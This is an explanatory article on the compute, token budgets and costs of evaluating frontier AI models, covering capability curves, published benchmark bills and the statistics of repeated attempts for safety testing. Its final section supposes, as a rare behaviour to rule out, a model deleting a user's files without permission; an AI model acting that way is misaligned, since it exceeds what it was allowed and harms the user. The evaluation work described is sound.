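# Limits on compute for evaluating frontier AI models, 2026 to 2036

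## What evaluation compute is and how it is counted

Evaluation compute is the computation used to run an AI model in order to test it. The term is used mostly for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Such a model consists of billions of numbers adjusted during training, and nobody can yet tell from those numbers whether it could, for instance, break into a company's network. Testers usually find out by giving the model that kind of task and seeing how far it gets. Every run uses chips and electricity, and a thorough test takes thousands of runs.

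A safety programme is any group that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities or behaviour. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have their own teams, which hold the model's files and can run them on the company's chips. Governments have set up institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute. Outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, depend on whatever access a developer grants. A developer's team uses chip time that the company could have put to other work, while an outside evaluator is often billed for the text the model processes.

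### What happens in an evaluation

An evaluation starts with a set of tasks, each with a starting point and a way to tell success from failure. An attempt is one run of a model on one task. For tasks longer than a single question, the model works inside a scaffold, a program that carries out the model's commands on a computer and returns the results to it. The attempt ends when the model submits an answer or reaches its token budget, the most text the evaluator lets it process.

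Evaluators repeat attempts because models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can pass a task once and fail it the next time. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) gives an example from τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, where a success rate of 60% on single runs can fall to 25% when the model must pass all eight runs. If every task had the same 60% chance and the runs were independent, the model would pass all eight runs on fewer than 2% of tasks. The 25% therefore suggests that the model passes some tasks nearly every time and others only by luck, and a single run cannot show which are which.

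Evaluation compute also depends on the settings. An evaluator may try several scaffolds or token budgets, or run the model with its safeguards on and off. In one sweep that Hugging Face describes, the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold depending on how the experimenters had set up the agent.

The last step is scoring, which a program can sometimes do. When the output is more open-ended, a person or a second model grades it. In PaperBench, for example, the model has to replicate 20 research papers, and a judge model grades the work against 8,316 criteria. Bad scoring wastes the compute used to run the evaluation. In the original version of τ-bench's airline tasks, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of them.

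The amount of text that all this takes follows from one multiplication:

**total tokens = tasks × repeats × settings × tokens per attempt**

A token is the unit of text a model reads or writes, about three quarters of an English word. Tokens per attempt is an average that rises with the length of the task. Because the factors multiply, doubling both the number of repeats and the token budget quadruples the total if the model uses its whole budget.

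The identity leaves out the tokens used by judge models. It also leaves out reruns, which may be needed when attempts fail for technical reasons. Hugging Face reports environment errors in roughly 40% of runs on two agent benchmarks. Finally, it excludes the chips that some tasks provide for the model to use. METR's RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, gives the model between one and six Nvidia H100 chips for up to eight hours per task, however many tokens the model uses.

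### From tokens to arithmetic

A language model processes all the tokens of its input in parallel, since they are all available from the start. It generates its output one token at a time, because each new token depends on the one before, so every output token requires another pass through the model. Generating output is therefore slower than processing input, and memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip moves data between its memory and its arithmetic units) usually limits the speed of generation.

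The arithmetic per token is much the same in both stages. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, and FLOP/s is the number of these a chip performs per second. A model's parameters are the numbers adjusted during training. To process a token, the chip multiplies each parameter by a value computed from the text and adds the product to a running sum, which takes about 2 FLOP per parameter. Many models send each token through only part of the network, so the count includes only the parameters in that part, called active parameters. The rest take up memory but add no arithmetic for that token.

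The rule leaves out attention, the step in which the model relates a token to the text before it. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) counts the extra work per token as

2 × (d_k + d_v) × context length × heads × layers

where the heads are parallel comparisons within each layer, and d_k and d_v are the lengths of the lists of numbers that each comparison uses. Suppose a model has 100 billion active parameters, 80 layers, 64 heads per layer and d_k + d_v = 256. The parameters then cost 2×10¹¹ FLOP per token, and attention costs as much again once the context reaches about 76,000 tokens. For a long agent transcript, then, the simple rule can give half the true figure or less, though some model designs cut the attention work.

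### One evaluation in every unit

This example uses the same hypothetical model and ignores attention compute. The model processes 10 million tokens per attempt, and the evaluation has 100 tasks, 10 repeats and 3 settings, which makes 3,000 attempts.

| Unit | One attempt | Whole evaluation | Conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 10 million | 30 billion | × 3,000 attempts |
| FLOP | 2×10¹⁸ | 6×10²¹ | 2 × 100 billion parameters per token |
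| H100-hours | 2.8 | about 8,300 | 2×10¹⁴ FLOP/s per chip |
| Money | about $7 | about $21,000 | $2.50 per H100-hour |
| Electricity | about 4 kWh | about 12 MWh | 1.4 kW per chip |

The first two rows are simple arithmetic, given a fixed model and token count. The rows below them depend on assumptions of varying quality.

The speed is the least certain assumption. Nvidia rates the H100, a data-centre chip it launched in 2022, at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 16-bit arithmetic, so the example assumes that a fifth of the chip's capacity goes into useful work. Epoch AI fitted a model of chip performance to 111 benchmark runs of the open model Kimi K2.5 and arrived at 65% of peak arithmetic speed but only 30% of peak memory bandwidth. At 65%, an evaluation that involved only reading would need about 2,600 H100-hours instead of 8,300. One with long contexts and poorly filled chips could need far more.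 The chip-hour figure, and the cost and energy figures derived from it, therefore seem uncertain by a factor of three in either direction.

Efficiency also depends on running many attempts at once. The chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory for every step of writing, and one fetch can serve all the attempts in progress. In Epoch AI's calculation for a rack of 72 newer Nvidia chips, throughput rises until about 870 users share the rack if their requests are short, or about 130 if their inputs are 25,000 tokens long. The hypothetical model would not fit on one H100, which has 80 GB of memory, because its 100 billion parameters take 100 GB at one byte each. The 2.8 H100-hours are therefore one attempt's share of a busy group of chips, and an evaluator who ran a single attempt alone would use many more H100-hours.

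An H100 draws up to about 0.7 kW, and doubling that allows for the rest of the server, the network and the cooling. The resulting 12 MWh is slightly more than an average American home uses in a year. At an assumed 10 cents per kWh, the electricity costs about $1,200, which the rental price already includes.

Such figures are also comparable only if they include the same tokens. If an attempt takes 100 steps and each step adds 2,000 tokens to the transcript, the finished transcript is 200,000 tokens long. But if the scaffold sends the whole transcript back to the model at every step, and the model processes it afresh each time, the model processes 10.1 million tokens in total. Serving systems can avoid most of this by storing intermediate results, which would cut the arithmetic in this example about fiftyfold. The table assumes that the model processes all 10 million tokens.

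Analysts often state computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match it. The conversion depends on whether one matches arithmetic speed or memory bandwidth. By the specifications Epoch AI uses, each chip in the newer rack does about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s in 4-bit arithmetic, about five times the H100's 8-bit speed. Its memory bandwidth is 8 terabytes a second, only about 2.4 times the H100's. A chip counted as five H100-equivalents by arithmetic speed may therefore perform more like two and a half in an evaluation where the model mostly generates text.

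### Renting chips and buying tokens

The price of $2.50 per H100-hour is a convention that Hugging Face used in April 2026, and it is now a little low. In mid-October 2026 an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The two measures draw on different data and are not directly comparable, but the example would cost about $23,000 at the first price and $29,000 at the second. Long commitments have been cheaper, with one-year contracts at $2.35 an hour in March 2026, up from $1.70 in October 2025, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*.

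At $2.50 an hour, the 30 billion tokens cost about $0.69 per million. A customer who buys tokens through a developer's paid interface pays a list price per million, with separate rates for input and output. Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model since superseded, cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens. If nine in ten tokens are input, the example would cost $630,000 at those rates, before any discount for stored text. That is an extreme case, and the same tokens would have cost about $3,900 on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small and equally dated model. This is less than the cost of the chips for the hypothetical model.

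Closed models typically cost perhaps five times as much as open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Epoch AI estimates that $300 a day buys about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from the open-weight Kimi K2.6. Ornn, a company that sells price data, reports in *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* that the cheapest open-weight model of comparable intelligence completes a task for roughly a fifth of what a closed model costs. If the hypothetical model carried a similar premium, its 30 billion tokens would cost around $100,000.

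Closed models are priced higher than open-weight models partly because they face less direct competition. Any company with chips can serve an open-weight model, so competition pulls its price towards the cost of running it. A closed model has one developer, which sets the price and uses the revenue to pay for research and training too. Part of the gap may also come from closed models doing more arithmetic per token, though this is hard to check because developers rarely publish the size of their models. Ornn puts the cost of running open-weight models on rented chips at $0.12 to $0.35 per million output tokens, but this assumes full utilisation and so understates the cost for most renters who use the chips less. Someone who keeps them busy half the time pays twice as much per token.

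Most outside evaluators cannot choose between renting chips and buying tokens. Renting chips only helps if they have the model's parameters, which developers of closed models rarely share. To evaluate a closed model, an outsider must buy tokens or persuade the developer to provide them for free.

Token prices and chip rents moved in opposite directions during the year, according to *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026). Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said in November that token prices had fallen nearly 60% since May, while customers renewing rentals of chips from the H100's generation paid up to twice their original rate (Observer, *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips*, 2026). Nvidia benefits if people believe its old chips hold their value, but the rental indexes also show rents rising. One plausible explanation for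 the split is that each chip now produces more tokens and a larger share of tokens comes from small models. An evaluation's cost in dollars therefore goes out of date within months, while its token count stays useful for longer. In December 2026, S&P Global Energy, a publisher of commodity prices, began quoting prices for rented H100s both per hour and per million output tokens.

### What can run out

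Money, hardware, electricity and time with the model can each limit the size of an evaluation. Money is the obvious limit for an outsider who pays by the token. Hardware can be a limit even for evaluators with enough money. SemiAnalysis found that on-demand chips of every type were sold out in early 2026, although the world's total capacity is far larger than any single test needs. Epoch AI counted 3.4 million of Nvidia's newest chips at the end of 2025, which together could process 30 billion tokens with a model like Kimi K2.6 in under a second.

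Electricity hardly shows on one evaluator's bill. It matters further back, because it limits how many chips anyone can switch on.

Adding chips shortens an evaluation only up to a point. A hundred H100s would finish the example in about three and a half days, and a thousand in a little over eight hours. But if each attempt writes a million of its 10 million tokens one after another, at 35 tokens a second (the slowest speed that Epoch AI assumes users will accept), the writing alone takes about eight hours. Beyond roughly a thousand chips, finishing sooner therefore requires faster writing rather than more hardware.

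## Why testing longer tasks takes more compute

Tokens per attempt is the hardest factor in an evaluation's token count to set in advance. An evaluator who sets the token budget too low stops attempts that would have succeeded, and these look the same as attempts the model could never have finished. Studies from 2026 suggest this happens most on long tasks and on tasks where the model can check its own work.

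### Capability curves

Test-time compute is the compute a model uses while working on a task, as opposed to the compute that went into training it. A capability curve shows a model's measured success as a function of the token budget. Evaluators do not need a separate test for each budget. They can run every attempt once with a large budget and record how many tokens the model had used when it first succeeded. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, define the curve at budget t as

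S(t) = (1/N) × Σ sᵢ × [κᵢ ≤ t]

where N is the number of attempts, sᵢ is the best score of attempt i (usually 1 or 0), and κᵢ is the number of tokens at which the attempt first reached that score. The bracket equals 1 if the attempt got there within the budget and 0 if it did not.

A curve built this way never falls as the token budget grows. If it is still rising at the largest budget tested, some of the failed attempts would probably have succeeded with more tokens, so the final score is a lower bound on what the model can do. Readers often cannot tell whether a published score is such a lower bound. McFadyen and colleagues found that 42 of 61 published sources gave no token limit.

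METR (2026) points out in a review of capability metrics that the early part of a long attempt is an imperfect substitute for a short one, because a model told it has 50 million tokens may work differently from one told it has a million.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published several sets of these curves in 2026. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March, covers hacking tasks that AISI and the security company Irregular keep private. AISI gave models up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular gave them up to 1,000 turns. A compaction tool let the models continue after the transcript became too long for them to read at once. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after using between 10 and 50 million tokens, so an evaluation capped at 10 million would have counted those tasks as beyond the models' ability.

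Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. That is 25 points over 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points per doubling. If the pattern held, the next 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens per attempt.

### Where more tokens help

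The March study covered only hacking. McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, followed it in June with a wider one. They ran six models on five benchmarks. Three were successive releases from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three were successive releases from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4). Each model made ten attempts at every task, and in five of those attempts it was told after each answer whether it was right. It could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, though a judge model ended the attempt if the answers kept repeating. The paper also reuses AISI's data from two cyber tests of a different set of models.

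| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical published budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 86 | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
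| HealthBench (medical advice) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |
| Cyber tasks | 71 | not given | 50 million | not given |
| The Last Ones (network attack) | 1 | not given | 100 million | not given |

The gains are measured from the top of the typical budget range to the largest budget tested. The two gains of almost 12 points vary widely between models, and the FrontierMath gain is based on only twelve tasks.

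The gains on software are small because some published evaluations already allow 7 or 16 million tokens on these benchmarks, and by then the models have made most of their gains. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary from July, reports a larger gain from a lower starting point. Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the same two software benchmarks by about 25%. (AISI does not specify whether it means percentage points.) Published evaluations that stop below a million tokens miss a good deal of these gains.

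McFadyen and colleagues count a curve as flat if it gains less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens at the right-hand edge. By that standard, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten were still improving on the cyber tasks at 50 million. On HealthBench, all six flattened within 16,000 tokens.

According to AISI, extra compute helps most when the model can check its work, such as by running code or trying out an exploit. A model giving medical advice has nothing to test it against. The results on Humanity's Last Exam fit this explanation: the chance to resubmit added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and only 9 when it was not. A model attempting an exploit gets this feedback automatically, because the exploit either works or fails. But the HealthBench plateau could also come from the scaffold or the model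 that graded the answers, and the paper does not rule this out.

### One long attempt or many short ones

An evaluator with 50 million tokens for a task can use them all on one attempt or split them into ten attempts of 5 million. Splitting helps if success is partly luck. A model with a 5% chance per attempt has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. But if the task needs 20 million tokens, all ten attempts will fail.

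Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues find in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* that successful attempts at the same task tend to use a similar number of tokens. The success rate on a single task therefore rises steeply around one token budget. The curve for a whole benchmark is smooth because it combines many tasks, each with its steep rise at a different budget. The paper's full evaluation makes five attempts at each of 107 tasks, with a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt. That is up to 27 billion tokens for one model, close to the 30 billion in the previous section's example.

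McFadyen and colleagues compared ten short attempts with one long one, using the same total token budget, and counted a task as solved if any attempt solved it. Ten short attempts scored 19 points higher on Humanity's Last Exam and 28 points higher on HealthBench, but only 3 to 6 points higher on the software and mathematics benchmarks. On SWE-Bench Pro, splitting the budget did not help until the total reached at least 23 million tokens. Newer models also gained less from splitting. On FrontierMath, three of the six models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

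The HealthBench result qualifies the plateau described above, because making new attempts kept improving results after making each attempt longer had stopped helping. However, taking the best of ten answers only helps someone who can tell which is best, as a hacker usually can but a patient often can't.

Sometimes the best way to split a token budget is between the extremes of one long session and many short ones. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) reports that, on a shape-packing puzzle with a total budget of 100 million tokens, three sessions beat one long session by 264 Elo points and ten short sessions by 355. On the usual Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players, these leads mean winning about 82% and 89% of comparisons. This result comes from one puzzle, so it doesn't show that three sessions are best in general. But an evaluator who doesn't know the best split has to try several,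 and each one is another setting to test.

### How tokens grow with task length

AISI's July summary also relates tokens to the length of the task. It takes 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of AISI's own cyber tasks, and plots the fewest tokens with which any model solved each one against the time a skilled person would need. The points follow a power law:

tokens = a × (human time)ᵇ

AISI puts the exponent b at roughly 0.7 to 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long takes about five times as many tokens if b is 0.7, and ten times as many if b is 1.0.

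AISI also says that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. These figures don't fit the stated exponent. The other values in the table below are calculated from an assumed one million tokens for a one-hour task.

| Exponent | One minute | One hour | 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 57,000 | 1 million | 13 million |
| 1.0 | 17,000 | 1 million | 40 million |
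| 1.43 | 2,900 | 1 million | 190 million |
| AISI's description | thousands | millions | billions |

Going from thousands of tokens to billions would require an exponent of about 1.8. One possible explanation is that AISI fitted human time as a function of tokens, the reverse of the formula above. The exponent for predicting tokens from time would then be 1/0.7, or about 1.43, rather than 0.7. If AISI also meant a calendar week of 168 hours, the last figure would be about 1.5 billion tokens, which matches its description.

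*Think Fast* (2026) does fit the relation in that direction. It studies how difficult a question can be before models fail to answer it without writing out their reasoning, and measures difficulty in both human time and reasoning tokens. Its slope of 0.85 means that ten times the human time corresponds to about 15 times the tokens. That would suggest an exponent a little above 1, though the questions are quite unlike long agent tasks.

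For a week-long task, the choice of exponent changes the compute an evaluation needs by a factor of about 15 between the lowest and highest rows of the table.

Individual tasks also fall far from any such line. The Last Ones is a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, or 1.5 million tokens per human hour. By contrast, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks in AISI's ordinary cyber suite every time, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. AISI estimates that these tasks take an expert at least eight hours each, so the model needed at most about 0.3 million tokens per human hour. The human times are uncertain because AISI timed people on only a little over a third of the suite and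 relied on expert estimates for the rest.

The data also cover only software and hacking tasks, where models can test their work as they go. Tasks that give little feedback might follow a different trend or no trend at all.

Another problem is that AISI counts only the success that used the fewest tokens on each task. The typical success uses more, so an evaluator who budgeted exactly the amount on the line would cut off many attempts that were on course to succeed. The data also leave out tasks that no model solved within its budget. These are likely to be long tasks that need a lot of tokens, so the line would probably be steeper if they were included.

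### What a fixed budget does to the longest tasks

A fixed token budget runs out on the longest tasks first, whatever the exact exponent relating token use to task length. At a million tokens per human hour, a budget of 2.5 million covers tasks of up to two and a half hours. The same budget would stop the model an eighth of the way through a 20-hour task. The score for the whole suite then doesn't distinguish between tasks the model failed and tasks it lacked the tokens to finish.

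This particularly affects the time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. In AISI's July estimates, the best models' horizon at an 80% success rate rises from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. One recent model's horizon rose from 40 minutes to 4 hours. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a similar finding at a 50% success rate from Lyptus Research, an independent group. The horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 hours at 2 million tokens to 10.5 hours at 10 million. Doubling the horizon took about 2.9 times the tokens in AISI's estimates and 2.5 times in Lyptus's. Both are closer to the steeper reading of the power law than to an exponent of 1.0 or below.

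The 14-hour figure deserves caution because the longest task in AISI's suite in May took 12 hours. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, the estimate is an extrapolation. The 2-hour figure is also hard to reconcile with Mythos Preview's perfect record on tasks of eight hours or more at the same budget. AISI may have left that model out of the July estimate, or failures on shorter tasks may have lowered the fitted horizon.

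The token budget also affects how fast models seem to improve. For models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI concludes that newer models benefit more from extra tokens, so tests with a small fixed budget miss more of their ability than they did for older models.

AISI kept the 2.5-million cap in May to make models comparable over time, and because without it the best models solved so much of the suite that AISI could not calculate a horizon. A larger budget is therefore of limited use without longer tasks, which themselves need larger budgets.

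McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved tasks with fewer output tokens on four of six benchmarks. But most of the progress came from solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently. Token savings on old tasks do little to reduce the compute an evaluator needs, because the evaluator has to keep moving on to longer tasks.

### Tasks that take people weeks

The longest tasks so far come from *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR. Models must rebuild 25 existing programs without seeing the source code, and each rebuilt program must match the original's output exactly, including on tests the model never saw. Epoch AI's original study allowed a billion tokens per attempt for all but the largest programs.

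Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes that an engineer without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks. The best versions failed one of 2,001 tests, so the model did not strictly solve the task. Models may also have seen the original programs in training. Epoch AI doubts that memorisation explains most of the results, because models rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed to rebuild others they had memorised.

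Larger programs take far more compute. One attempt ran for 19 days and cost $2,600. According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, every model failed on the largest programs, and the best model solved 56% of the benchmark.

For its public leaderboard, Epoch AI now allows 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt. With 30 tasks and three attempts at each, one model could use up to 900 billion tokens, thirty times the total in the previous section's example. Most of these would be repeated input, because a model writing 35 tokens a second produces only about 21 million in a week and can approach 10 billion only by repeatedly rereading its own transcript.

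*Distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks use*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, separates two reasons why models use more compute than they used to. They may be spending more on the same amount of work, or they may be doing bigger tasks. The essay suggests measuring the model's cost as a share of what a person would cost. Assuming an engineer costs $100 an hour, the gotree attempt cost between 0.4% and 3% of the human price. The attempt was expensive by benchmark standards because the task was so big, even though the model cost little compared with a person. Evaluation compute would therefore keep growing with task length even if models never used more compute for the same work.

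### How large a budget is enough

One of the two main ways to decide where to stop is to keep raising the budget until the curve flattens. AISI is working towards this with what it calls minimum informative budgets, which it sets by checking whether a model completes additional tasks when given more compute. METR similarly described its original time-horizon tests as giving models enough tokens to reach a plateau. This approach is attractive because the result doesn't depend on token prices or on guesses about who will use the model. It also distinguishes a model that can't do a task from one that ran out of tokens.

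But some curves don't flatten within any budget that evaluators have tried, and METR notes that the plateau is then undefined. On AISI's cyber tasks, none of the ten models' curves flattened. If success keeps rising with the logarithm of the budget, each equal gain in success multiplies the required budget by the same factor.

A plateau can also be an artefact of the test. On FrontierMath, 94% of the attempts without feedback ended because the model kept giving the same answer, and only 6% ran out of tokens. A scaffold that pushed the model to try something else might have kept the curve rising. Plateaus also shift from one generation of models to the next, so an evaluator would have to find the plateau again for each new model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds a plateau in every release period it examined,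 but the largest useful budget grew over time.

The other approach is to test with as much compute as a realistic attacker or user could afford. McFadyen and colleagues note that the top of the curve is informative about well-resourced actors, and the bottom about misuse by people with less money. This approach gives evaluators a stopping point even if the curve never flattens, and it ties the test to the actual risk, since few people can carry out an attack that costs ten million dollars in tokens.

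Irregular proposes a related measure, cost per success, which divides the cost of all attempts by the number that succeed. It is high at small budgets, where almost no attempts succeed, and rises again at large ones, where attempts that won't succeed run for longer. AISI suggests looking for the budget where it is lowest. That is a sensible guide to what an attack would cost, but it would not be enough to find a model's limits. A task with no successes has no cost per success, so the measure can't show whether ten times the budget would produce the first one.

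The weakness of attacker-based budgets is that they depend on who the attacker is assumed to be. AISI's attempts with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. A criminal with $10,000 could therefore pay for more than 160 attempts even at $60 each, and a government could pay for thousands of times as many. Comparing the model with human labour narrows the range somewhat. In METR's framework, a rational attacker would stop spending on tokens once the next dollar would buy more from a person than from the model. However, many attackers can't hire an expert at any price, or wouldn't want to reveal their plan to one.

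Attackers can also afford more tokens as prices fall. By Nvidia's figure, token prices dropped nearly 60% between May and November 2026, so the same money bought about two and a half times as many tokens by the end. In AISI's example of a model that gains 5.4 points each time the token budget doubles, this would add about 7 points to the attacker's success rate without any change to the model. People keep using a model long after its evaluation, so the evaluator has to guess the lowest price that tokens will reach during that period.

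For hacking, the two approaches currently lead to much the same recommendation, because the curves are still rising at 50 million tokens and almost any attacker could afford more than that. The approaches differ on tasks like the largest in MirrorCode, where a single attempt can cost thousands of dollars and still fail. For these tasks, it seems reasonable to stop at the plateau or at the attacker's likely budget, whichever comes first. A safety programme that can't afford to reach either has to extrapolate from cheaper attempts, or publish its score as a lower bound along with the budget it used.

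## What evaluations of frontier models cost

Published costs of testing a single model range from less than a dollar to more than $200,000. Most of these figures come from researchers who build benchmarks, and fewer are available for safety programmes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that METR makes about 1,000 attempts per model, six at each task, but gives no dollar total. When the philosopher Toby Ord asked METR for its benchmarking costs, he learned they were harder to work out than he had assumed.

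### Documented bills

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports runs of nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web browsing, science and customer service. Hugging Face gives the costs of running PaperBench and GAIA, a set of questions that an AI assistant answers by searching the web. These three costs are out of date because they are for tests of models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, which newer models have long surpassed.

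Several publications from 2026 report evaluation costs for newer models. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) asked nine models to prove 341 mathematical results in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and capped each attempt at $200. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) covers 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a cap of $300. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists the costs of running the model on puzzle games that come without instructions. *CLASHarness* (2026) tests how agents handle conflicts with other agents while using a computer, and *EarthVerse* (2026) tests them on earth science and natural hazards.

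| Evaluation | Models | What the money bought | Bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench | o1 (history) | One attempt at each of 20 papers, with grading | about $9,500 |
| GAIA | o3 (history) | One agent, all questions once | up to $2,829 |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | 9 models (history) | 21,730 attempts on 9 benchmarks | about $40,000 |
| EarthVerse | 1 model | The whole test once | $43 to $3,272 |
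| CLASHarness | 11 models | 600 rounds per model | $14,740 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | The semi-private games at one setting | $17,332 to $49,791 |
| FrontierMath Erdős | GPT-6 Astra | One attempt at each of 68 problems | about $20,000 |
| FrontierMath Erdős, with extra attempts | GPT-6 Astra | About 190 attempts, many with larger budgets | over $220,000 |
| AutoformBench | 9 models | 3,069 attempts | $125,606 |

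An average attempt cost about $1.84 on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and $41 on AutoformBench. The difference fits the link between task length and tokens in the previous section, but the tasks are too different for the two figures to show a trend.

Failed attempts accounted for 61.8% of the cost of AutoformBench. The average failure cost about $57 and the average success $28, because a model can stop once it finds a proof but may otherwise continue until its budget runs out. Attempts at the 59 tasks that no model solved cost nearly $30,000. On FrontierMath Erdős, five models made a total of 340 attempts and solved two problems, so more than 99% of the roughly $102,000 spent went on failures. Evaluators can't avoid this expense by choosing easier tasks, because a test that a model always passes doesn't show the limits of its abilities.

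Lowering a model's reasoning setting doesn't always save money. In ARC Prize's standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% for $26,098 at its highest reasoning setting and 35.2% for $49,791 with reasoning turned off. One likely reason is that a model that plays a game well finishes it in fewer moves. ARC Prize tested six reasoning settings in each of two setups, at a total cost of about $358,500. It would have been hard to predict which setting would score highest or cost least.

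Spending more on an evaluation doesn't guarantee a higher score. *Frontier3DBench* (2026), a test of building 3D scenes with code, reports a score of 66.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol at about $1 per task and 62.3 for Claude Opus at about $21. On GAIA, one agent scored 28.5% for $2,828 and another scored 57.6% for $1,686.

Most of these figures are estimates at list prices, which are usually higher than what a developer pays to run its own model. But the figures leave out staff time. METR has several people review suspicious attempts by hand, and its whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

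### Why repeats multiply the cost

If a model succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the standard error of its measured success rate over n attempts is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

If a model's true success rate is 50%, 100 attempts give a standard error of 5 percentage points, so the measured rate will usually fall within 10 points of the true one. Halving the error takes 400 attempts, and reducing it to half a point takes 10,000. Measuring the difference between two models with the same precision takes more attempts, since both scores have errors. If two models have success rates near 50% that differ by 5 points, each needs about 770 attempts before the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero.

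The formula treats every attempt as equally informative, but a second attempt at the same task usually adds less than a first attempt at a new one. Suppose the evaluator wants to know how a model performs on a kind of task, and has N examples with K attempts at each. The error is then

SE² = (B + W/K)/N

where B is the variance in the model's true success rate between tasks, and W is the average variance between attempts at the same task. More repeats reduce only the second term. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025), in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, suggest estimating both terms from ten attempts at each of 100 questions. Once W/K is much smaller than B, further repeats are hardly worth the money.

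Repeated attempts at the same tasks can soon stop adding much precision, as METR's results for GPT-5 show. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, one attempt at each of 100 tasks of this length gives a standard error of 5.0 percentage points, and six attempts at each give 4.2. Spreading the same 600 attempts over 600 different tasks would give 2.0. But new tasks also cost money, because METR pays skilled people to attempt most of its tasks to find out how long they take.

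Arnal and colleagues gave each model only one attempt per task in their main test because of the expense. To check whether this was enough, they had two models attempt 72 of the tasks three times. Each model got the same result all three times on 69 of the 72, so a single attempt gives a fairly reliable score on these tasks.

On FrontierMath Erdős, GPT-6 Astra solved three problems at the edge of its ability in only some of its attempts: one in two of four, and two others in one of three each, counting both the benchmark run and additional attempts. All the solutions to these problems cost more than $300, so the benchmark's cap would have stopped those attempts before they succeeded. The additional attempts raised the number of solved problems from two to five and the cost from $20,000 to over $220,000.

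Evaluators with limited money often choose breadth over repeats. In *RestoreBench* (2026), a test of repairing simulated power grids, 1,932 attempts cost $978, so the researchers tested more models and setups instead of repeating any. Hugging Face estimates that running everything eight times would have raised the cost of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard from $40,000 to $320,000. At the same multiple, AutoformBench would cost about $1 million. By October 2026 the leaderboard's data covered 29,923 attempts and 54 models, but *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) notes that many combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark were still missing because agent evaluations are expensive.

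### Ruling out rare behaviour

Safety programmes also need to know about things a model does very rarely, such as deleting a user's files without permission. If a model does this with probability p per attempt, the chance of seeing no case in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

An evaluator who makes 3/p attempts and sees no case can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below p. For a rate of 1 in 10,000, this takes 30,000 attempts. At 10 million tokens each, those attempts use 300 billion tokens, ten times the total in the first section's example.

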